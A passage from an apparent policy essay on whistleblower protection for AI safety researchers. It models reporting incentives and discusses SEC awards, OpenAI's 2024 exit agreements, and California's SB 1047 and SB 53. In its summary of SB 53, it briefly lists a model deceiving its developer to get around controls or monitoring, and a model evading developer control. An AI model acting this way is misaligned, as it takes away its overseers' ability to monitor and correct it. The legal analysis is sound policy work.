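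The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, down from $255 million to 47 people the year before. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, an article for an advocacy outlet, puts the total for 2023 at $600 million. By 10 August 2026 the SEC had awarded $88 million in the 2026 fiscal year, nearly 90 per cent of it to three people. Wang's figures give an average award of more than $3 million, up from $1.25 million in 2025, which contradicts the article's title. The median award was below $500,000.

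Most people who send a tip earn nothing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, about 12,000 of them from two people. Awards usually come years after the tip, so dividing 48 by the remaining 15,000 does not give the exact odds, but an employee can expect a low chance of an award.

To see what an award does to the researcher's decision, let A be the award she would receive if the authority acts. She now reports if

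q(V + A) > r(1 − s)C.

In the worked example, q is 0.1, V is $5 million and, without job protection, the right side is $1 million. An award would have to exceed $5 million to make her report, so if awards are 30 per cent of what the authority collects, it must collect about $17 million. An award of $1.25 million, the 2025 average, would raise the left side only to $625,000, which is not enough. A statute that restored 40 per cent of her loss was also too weak to change her mind in the original example, but combined with this award it would make her report, because it would lower the right side to $600,000.

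All of this depends on the authority's willingness to act. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often do not know about a regulator's whistleblower programme, or doubt that the regulator will investigate a tip. Recent news about the SEC may well add to such doubts. The agency lost 17 per cent of its staff in fiscal year 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, it denied all 24 award claims it decided, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

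### A better remedy for those who go outside

Dodd-Frank also contains its own ban on retaliation, which gives employees more than section 806 does. They can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and recover double their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this ban does not protect employees who had reported only inside their company.

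Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owned data centres, complained to senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he told the SEC anything. The court noted that Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers could have used section 806 but missed its deadline.

The statute's text supports the court's reading, but that reading gives a cautious employee a reason to contact the SEC before she speaks to her managers. The Fifth Circuit had created the same incentive for nuclear inspectors in 1984. Filing a report improves the employee's legal protection but reduces her leverage, because her managers can no longer prevent the report by making concessions.

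An employee might file quietly with the SEC and then raise the problem at work. The court said that someone who has done both is protected even if the company punishes her only for the internal complaint.

The SEC's award rules, by contrast, encourage her to raise the problem inside the company first. She may get a larger percentage if she uses the company's internal reporting system, and if she goes to the SEC within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC treats the date of that report as the date she came to it. She can therefore give managers about four months to fix the problem and still keep the earlier date. Waiting much longer is risky, since the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in the 2025 fiscal year.

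### Do firms behave better when reporting is safer?

Employees expose a good deal of fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 per cent, more than auditors or the SEC. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees accounted for 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in industries without that opportunity. The gap suggests that awards encourage reports, but it does not establish that they do, because health care differs from other industries in many ways and the study could count only frauds that somebody had discovered.

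Unemployment benefits allow a better test of the employee's decision. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits, which reduce C by making job loss less costly. Employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. This is evidence of a causal effect if nothing else that affected complaints changed along with the benefits.

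The extra violations also suggest that many of the new complaints had merit, whereas protection produced many false reports in the Hamburg experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues. The increase was concentrated in firms with weak employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. The employee's inequality predicts this pattern, because a cut in C matters more when r is high.

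None of this shows that firms became safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) looked at injury rates. From the 1970s, state courts increasingly recognised a "public policy exception" to at-will employment, which came to bar employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. The study compared the change in injury rates in states that adopted it with the change over the same years in states that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. This comparison shows the exception's causal effect if injury rates in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

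Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11 to 13 per cent, starting the year after adoption and continuing for several years. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. Johnson and colleagues credit the exception with about 14 per cent of the decline in fatal injury rates over roughly the same period. The effect was larger in unionised firms. Johnson and colleagues argue that unions make a worker's threat to file a claim more credible by explaining the law and helping with the paperwork, which corresponds to a higher p in the model.

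So job protection can change what firms do without any cash award. But its effect depended on how much retaliation would cost the employer. Under the public policy exception, a fired worker could sue for punitive damages, which can be far larger than lost pay. Statutes that banned retaliation usually exposed employers to less liability and had less effect. Statutes protecting workers who filed compensation claims had no detectable effect on injuries. Those protecting whistleblowers seemed to reduce injuries somewhat, though this result depended on the method of analysis. The reductions were larger in states whose statutes imposed heavier penalties.

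The study cannot show what job protection does where no authority will act on a report. Every state in it had a workers' compensation system, in which a successful claim generally raises the employer's insurance premium, and federal inspectors could fine unsafe workplaces. A report could therefore already cost the employer money, and the courts only made reporting safer for workers. An AI developer often faces no comparable cost when one of its researchers warns that a model is dangerous.

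Laws that protect speech may also help. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and colleagues, examines state laws that make it harder to use lawsuits to silence critics. It compares workplaces of the same company in different states and finds that injuries fell where a state had adopted such a law, and fell more where the law was stronger. The comparison accounts for differences between companies, but not for everything else that may have changed in the adopting states. Injuries also fell more in industries where workers change jobs easily. If that pattern carries over to AI, it is encouraging for safety staff whom rival companies would gladly hire.

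*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) is the best-known study of whether Dodd-Frank deterred financial fraud. Berger and Lee's comparison group was companies that already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers because public pension funds in states with their own false-claims laws held their shares. They estimated that Dodd-Frank reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at newly exposed companies by 12 to 22 per cent relative to that group.

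This is also a difference-in-differences design, and it supports a causal reading if no other reform of those years affected the two groups differently. It does not separate the effect of the awards from that of the SEC's backing or the rest of the package, which included the retaliation remedy and, soon afterwards, Rule 21F-17, all of which the SEC also backed. The result is therefore good evidence for the combination but little evidence of what any one part would achieve alone.

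Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports employees made through internal hotlines at roughly a thousand public companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A high number of internal complaints may therefore be a sign that internal channels work, whereas the NRC's review group at Millstone took a high number of complaints to the regulator as a sign that they had failed. But the study found only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits. In that case, pushing employees to file more reports would not by itself prevent lawsuits.

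### A warning with no violation and no fine

A report of fraud usually concerns something that has already happened. Investigators can compare the published accounts with the company's records, and if the two differ, the SEC can punish the violation and pay the award from the fine. A safety researcher may instead be warning that a model could help somebody cause a disaster next year. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal.

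Without a violation, she gets little from any of the three instruments. Section 806 would not protect her, and the judges in Moberly's study rejected claims even from some employees who had reported actual fraud, because it was not a kind the section covers. Rule 21F-17 would not cover her conversation with an official about the model. She would receive no award, because there would be no sanction to pay it from.

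Awards work only if the law both creates violations and sets large enough fines. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, and Dodd-Frank pays awards only when sanctions exceed that amount. Even if California paid 30 per cent of the maximum penalty, the award A would be $300,000, which adds $30,000 to the left side of the researcher's inequality. Without job protection, she needs another $500,000.

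Even with larger fines, a warning that prevents a disaster might earn no award, because it may also prevent the violation that would have led to a fine. The SEC can reward people for stopping an ongoing fraud, as it did in fiscal year 2025 with an award of about $2 million, but in that case the company had already broken the law. A researcher who persuades her managers to fix a model before release has done what the public would most want from her, but an award based on a share of sanctions would pay her nothing.

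Securities law offers a way around some of these obstacles. Suppose a company tells investors that it completes certain safety tests before every release, and the researcher knows that it skipped them. If the tests matter to investors, the statement may be securities fraud. She could then report it to the SEC under the protection of Rule 21F-17 and might earn an award. If the company is publicly traded, section 806 would also cover her. But her claim would be that the company misled investors, so she would have nothing to report if the company openly told them it was releasing a model without the tests. The company could avoid such claims by running the tests it had promised or by promising fewer tests.

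## AI companies in 2023 and 2024: safety staff without a statute

In July 2023 OpenAI made a voluntary pledge to the White House about the safety of its models. By the following spring it had set a May launch date for a new model, GPT-4o, and some employees objected that this left too little time for safety tests. The company kept to the date. One of its representatives said it had "squeezed" the tests into a week, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald (2024), while a spokeswoman denied that it had cut corners. The employees who objected were in much the same position as the researcher in the worked example, because breaking the pledge would not in itself have been illegal.

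### What the law covered

Most of the people who work on the most capable models are in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report violations of the law. Employees can report to a public agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and they need only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. Employers may not adopt policies that prevent such reports.

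In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies, but describes a case it doesn't cover. Tests show that a model can, with a little coaxing, give very effective help to somebody making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. A tester who warns the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke a law or regulation.

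She may also be revealing a trade secret, and section 1102.5 does not protect employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from lawsuits and prosecution to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a public official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity would not help the tester, because she suspects no violation, and it does not stop a company from dismissing the people it covers.

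New York went further by also protecting reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, under Section 740 of its Labor Law, as the Whistleblowing International Network notes in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that does this, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. Neither state's law gave much protection to a tester working in San Francisco.

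She might still have sued under the public policy exception to at-will employment, the court-made rule that Johnson and colleagues found had reduced workplace injuries. Gantt, writing for a labour law blog, thinks an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious AI risk could win such a claim. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that the outcome is often hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help, because so much depends on how a particular court sees the facts. That uncertainty lowers s for an employee deciding whether to report.

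### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI often paid employees mostly in equity that vested over time, and employees assumed that vested equity was theirs to keep. But under exit documents the company had used since 2019, people who left could lose their vested equity if they did not sign a separation agreement. The agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, and even admitting that it existed would breach it.

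Vox later obtained hundreds of pages of these documents. In two cases the company gave a departing employee seven days to sign. When one of them asked for another week, a company representative refused. Most people signed. One employee refused and found a lawyer. The company then sent him new documents, which no longer threatened to cancel his equity but excluded him from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which employees of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Under those terms, he would have kept his shares but had no obvious way to sell them.

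Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI's governance team, told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that it should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, while Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. The gap may reflect rounding or the difficulty of valuing shares in a private company. In an online discussion started by forum user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal preserved his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

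In the employee's inequality, an agreement like this creates a large C for former employees, who have no job to lose. Suppose a former employee has $1.7 million at stake, is certain the company will take it, and expects no law to restore it. If she thinks her criticism has a one in ten chance of leading to action, she will speak only if that action is worth more than $17 million to her. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a written threat can keep r high even if the company never carries it out, because r is the employee's own estimate of the risk.

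### Why the company gave way

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The next day Altman apologised, said he had not known about the provision, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

On 22 May Vox published some of the leaked documents, including papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the papers contradicted his apology. His signature does not prove that he had read the clauses. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, later declared in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune,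 2025).

OpenAI then wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, including Kokotajlo's, whether or not they had signed. It also released people from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

No whistleblower statute required any of this. OpenAI conceded more each time Vox published more, which suggests that publicity, M in the model, was the main reason for the concessions. Kokotajlo made the publicity easier because he had not signed and could confirm in his own name what he had given up. OpenAI might have dropped the threat without the press, since its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had noticed the provision about a month earlier. But that same spring its representatives were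 still telling departing employees that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

Part of M was the reaction of OpenAI's own staff. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, understandably, since the provision put current employees' pay at risk too. A company that recruits people with equity needs them to trust that the equity is theirs.

OpenAI also lost little by this concession. It gave up a power that it said it had never used, so K was close to zero. Launching GPT-4o later, or making the change of direction that Kokotajlo had asked for, would have been a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI refused to do either. This matches the worked example's weak-authority case, although a single episode gives a model little support.

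### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

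- to make or enforce no agreement against criticising the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

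OpenAI had already granted much of the first request. The last would have been a much larger concession, because a company would lose control over some of its secrets whenever its internal process failed. In the model, that commitment would have made M a standing threat without requiring an authority to act. The signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until then.

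OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Neither remark committed the company to meeting the four requests. A hotline that reaches only the company does not give employees the route to regulators that the signatories wanted.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's retreat in May dealt with criticism and equity. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint and wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024, alleging that the company's agreements still broke, or had broken, the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release by their lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleges four violations. According to the lawyers, the non-disparagement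 clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The lawyers said employees also had to keep the agreements confidential and waive their right to whistleblower awards.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to tell past and current employees of their right to report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. It also said it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, but did not mention the exception it had made in May.

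Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the complaint. His staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July, but the company had not supplied them by the start of August. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman to request the new agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation since 2023. A week later two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent their own questions about OpenAI's protection of whistleblowers, as The Verge reported in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

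The SEC seldom comments on investigations, and its response to the complaint does not appear to be public. A fine would probably not have hurt OpenAI much, since the $10 million that D. E. Shaw paid over similar agreements is about 0.0125 per cent of the $80 billion at which investors then valued OpenAI. The complaint put more pressure on the company by giving members of both parties in Congress a reason to ask questions.

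### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He was a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said he received a formal warning for sharing the memo with some board members after a security incident. OpenAI later accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety planning for comment. He said the document contained nothing sensitive, and that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

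OpenAI says it dismissed an employee for disclosing confidential information. It told the New York Times in July that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Neither account has been tested in court. Weak security is not necessarily illegal, so the memo may not have been a protected disclosure under the law of the time, and a court might never have had to choose between the two accounts. If a statute with a contributing-factor standard had covered the memo, and he had shown that it played a part in his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him for the outside document alone.

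### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have filled much of this gap. SB 1047 required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. Its whistleblower section forbade them to prevent or punish reports to the state's attorney general or labour commissioner by employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The section protected employees who reported such a risk even if nobody had broken any law. It also covered contractors and required developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

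Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to protecting whistleblowers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some prominent opponents of the bill later approved of a narrower one that would protect whistleblowers.

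The veto did not change the legal position of the tester in the biological weapons example. Companies could still write broad confidentiality agreements, which could frighten a whistleblower into silence even if a court might refuse to enforce them against her. OpenAI had changed its own paperwork, but nothing required it to keep the change or other companies to follow. The bill would also have let the attorney general sue developers that broke its rules. In the model, the bill's whistleblower section would have raised p, and the rest of the bill would have raised q and L by giving the authority rules to enforce.

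### What staff could use instead

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left (Nolan 2025, in Fortune). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, had resigned in May. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and the two departures encouraged other former employees to speak out. Researchers who leave lose their future pay and can no longer see the next model's test results.

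The press achieved the most, but on a subject that was easy to report. Vox had documents that anyone could understand, and the story was about money that people had earned. A reporter would find it harder to show that a week of tests was too short, and an employee who supplied the results as proof could lose her job or be sued over trade secrets.

A collective letter spreads the risk, but not enough to make most current employees comfortable giving their names. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. Of the seven people who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked in the industry the letter criticised.

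Employees could also report concerns to a regulator without a statute written for them. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, that an image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. According to Tech Policy Press, Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

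The staff's scarce skills gave them much more leverage when nearly all of them acted together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman arranged to take most of the employees with him to Microsoft. Within days he was back in charge, and most of the board resigned. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since a pending investment would have let many of them sell shares worth millions. Safety staff alone could not have made the same threat, because OpenAI could still build and sell models without them.

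## California's SB 53: who may report what, and to whom (2025)

On 29 September 2025, Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It is narrower than SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom had vetoed exactly a year earlier. The act took effect in January 2026. It protects some safety staff who report a grave danger, even if their company has broken no law. It also requires the largest AI companies to keep the safety promises they publish, so any employee can report a broken promise as a violation of law.

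The Act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify, because developers do not have to publish how much computing they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. However, Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would govern companies like itself.

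### How the bill narrowed

Wiener's first version, from January 2025, contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. A copy from that March, AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), shows that the bill protected every employee of a developer. It counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. All of them could report a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

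The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, argued that a safety hazard in an established industry usually breaks some rule, so existing law already protects the person who reports it, but that dangerous behaviour at an AI company might break no rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, made a similar case, reasoning that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without help from insiders. The committee had received no timely letters of opposition.

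In July Wiener announced that he would add transparency rules based on the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto, according to a press release by Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors. Industry groups opposed the expanded bill. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis for the Assembly, shows that the bill still protected contractors on 2 September. Amendments dated 5 September removed contractors and limited the new protections to "covered employees", who work on particular risks.

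The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) noted that the bill no longer protected outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also noted that, since the committee first approved the bill, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and excused false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

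Some changes since March widened the protections. The threshold for deaths and injuries fell from 100 people to 50. The March text barred only company rules and policies that stopped employees from reporting, while the final Act also bars contracts that do so. It also lets employees report any violation of the new transparency rules.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details of who asked for the September amendments, and that his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's final analysis, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 29 to 8 the next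 day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
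- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The safety researcher in the worked example, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear who else does. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A court could also read it as covering only the few safety staff who work on catastrophic risks.

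The Act's notice requirement may help some employees find out whether they are covered. A frontier developer must inform covered employees of their rights, either by posting notices at work and sending equivalent ones to new and remote staff, or by writing to each covered employee every year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that chooses annual letters has to decide who is covered, and would then struggle to argue in court that someone who received a letter was not.

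A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from her company's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. She needs reasonable cause to believe this. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

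- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some very large dangers. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack does not count under the second item, however many people it kills, because a human is overseeing it. The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up across incidents. If a model helped many separate poisoners who each killed a few people, hundreds could die without any one incident passing the threshold. A purely financial disaster may not be covered either. An uncontrolled model that stole $1 billion would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the employee would still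 have to argue that it endangered public health or safety.

The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

New York and Illinois already had laws protecting reports of unsafe but legal practices, and the Public Press found others covering aviation, motor vehicles and railways. Wiener told the Public Press that he knew of no such earlier law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's law covers a serious danger to even one person, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims.

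SB 53 can protect a covered employee who reports a danger that lies entirely in the future, though critics have sometimes made the Act sound even narrower than it is. The Public Press reports that it mostly protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but they determine which employees are covered and what the company must report to the state, not which dangers an employee may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the Act requires only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists and sets no minimum probability.

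Rosenberg is right, though, that the employee has to judge something very uncertain before she reports, and a court may later disagree with her. Suppose the law would restore 60 per cent of her losses if her report qualifies, and she thinks there is a two in three chance that it does. Her expected recovery is then only 40 per cent of her losses (s = 0.4). In the worked example, the researcher reports if s is 0.6 but stays silent if it is 0.4, so doubt about the threshold could be enough to stop her from reporting.

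### Reporting a broken promise

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected any employee in California who reported a violation of law. SB 53 leaves that section in place and states that employees who are not "covered" can rely on it when they report violations of the new Act. Section 1102.5 now protects many more reports because the Act has made more of what AI companies do illegal.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects model weights. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, how far outsiders were involved, and the other steps it took to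 follow the framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

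If a large frontier developer now releases a model without following its own framework, it violates SB 53, and any of its employees can report the violation under section 1102.5. The framework can make it possible to find a violation without proving that the model would cause harm, just as the safety analysis at the Millstone nuclear plant allowed the NRC to find a violation without proving that the pool would boil.

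A company's failure to follow its own safety framework is easier to report than a danger. An employee who reports a danger has to judge what a model could do, whether the same information is available elsewhere and how many people might die. To report a broken promise, she compares what the framework says with what the company did. The state's Attorney General can make the same comparison without much knowledge of biology or machine learning, and can sue if the two differ. So q, the chance that the authority acts, should be higher for broken promises.

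More people can also report a violation. If five safety employees know that the company skipped a test, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. If forty product engineers also know, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of the forty-five does rises to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why managers might worry more about a violation that many employees can see than about a danger that only a few are protected in reporting.

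How much this helps depends on what the company promises. The Act sets no minimum standard of testing, and a violation is easier to show if the company promised four weeks of tests by outside specialists than if it promised only "appropriate" tests. A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. On the face of the text, it could drop a test, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later.

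Securities law gives companies a similar reason to promise less, but SB 53 makes it harder to promise nothing, because the framework has to address all ten subjects. Reporters and rival companies can also see when a company weakens a promise, because the change leaves a public record.

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is another limit. It could protect a company that wrongly said it had followed its framework, if its executives honestly believed it had. An employee can make that defence much weaker by telling the executives in writing that the company skipped a test. If they then publish the claim anyway, they will find it hard to show good faith. An internal warning can therefore give the employee leverage even if managers ignore it, because it makes a later false statement riskier for the company.

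SB 53's own whistleblower section also protects covered employees who report violations, and unlike section 1102.5, it has no exception for trade secrets. This helps them because the best evidence that a company skipped a test will often be a confidential document.

### Who may receive a report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to tell her manager first, and she is protected even if she never contacts the government. The Act therefore avoids the incentive to bypass internal reporting that *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* created under Dodd-Frank by limiting anti-retaliation protection to employees who had reported to the SEC.

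Section 1102.5 has a broader list of recipients, which lets an employee report a violation to any government or law enforcement agency, including OES. But OES is not a listed recipient when a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law, even though it receives companies' own incident reports.

The Act does not define "federal authority." Both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it includes members of Congress, whom Sarbanes-Oxley expressly names. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the Act strongly suggests California's, since it says covered employees may use the hotline that California's Attorney General runs.

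The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that an older law requires the Attorney General to keep hotline callers' names confidential during the initial review. That protection does not clearly extend to a full investigation, when the company has the most reason to wonder who made the report. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not requiring the authorities to protect a whistleblower's identity, though the Act does exempt covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

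SB 53 bars a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. In 2024, lawyers for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SB 53 would forbid a company to apply such a term to a covered employee who wanted to report a catastrophic danger, though it would not forbid an agreement never to criticise the company in public.

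The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention the threat of lost equity that silenced OpenAI's departing staff. Cancelling an employee's shares because she had contacted the Attorney General would probably count as retaliation. It is less certain whether she could invoke the Act after leaving, because its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

The Act does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have done nothing, whereas the EU's directive protects her in those circumstances. The lack of express protection in the Act weakens her bargaining position considerably.

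If the managers expect a report to stay secret unless the Attorney General sues, the publicity cost M arrives only with probability q. The expected cost of refusing the researcher's request is then

pq(L + M).

With the earlier numbers (p = 0.5, q = 0.1, L = $1 million and M = $20 million), this comes to about $1 million, compared with about $10 million when every report led to publicity. The managers would no longer accept a delay that cost $5 million unless they thought the Attorney General would act on nearly half of all reports.

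### The internal channel

Each large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

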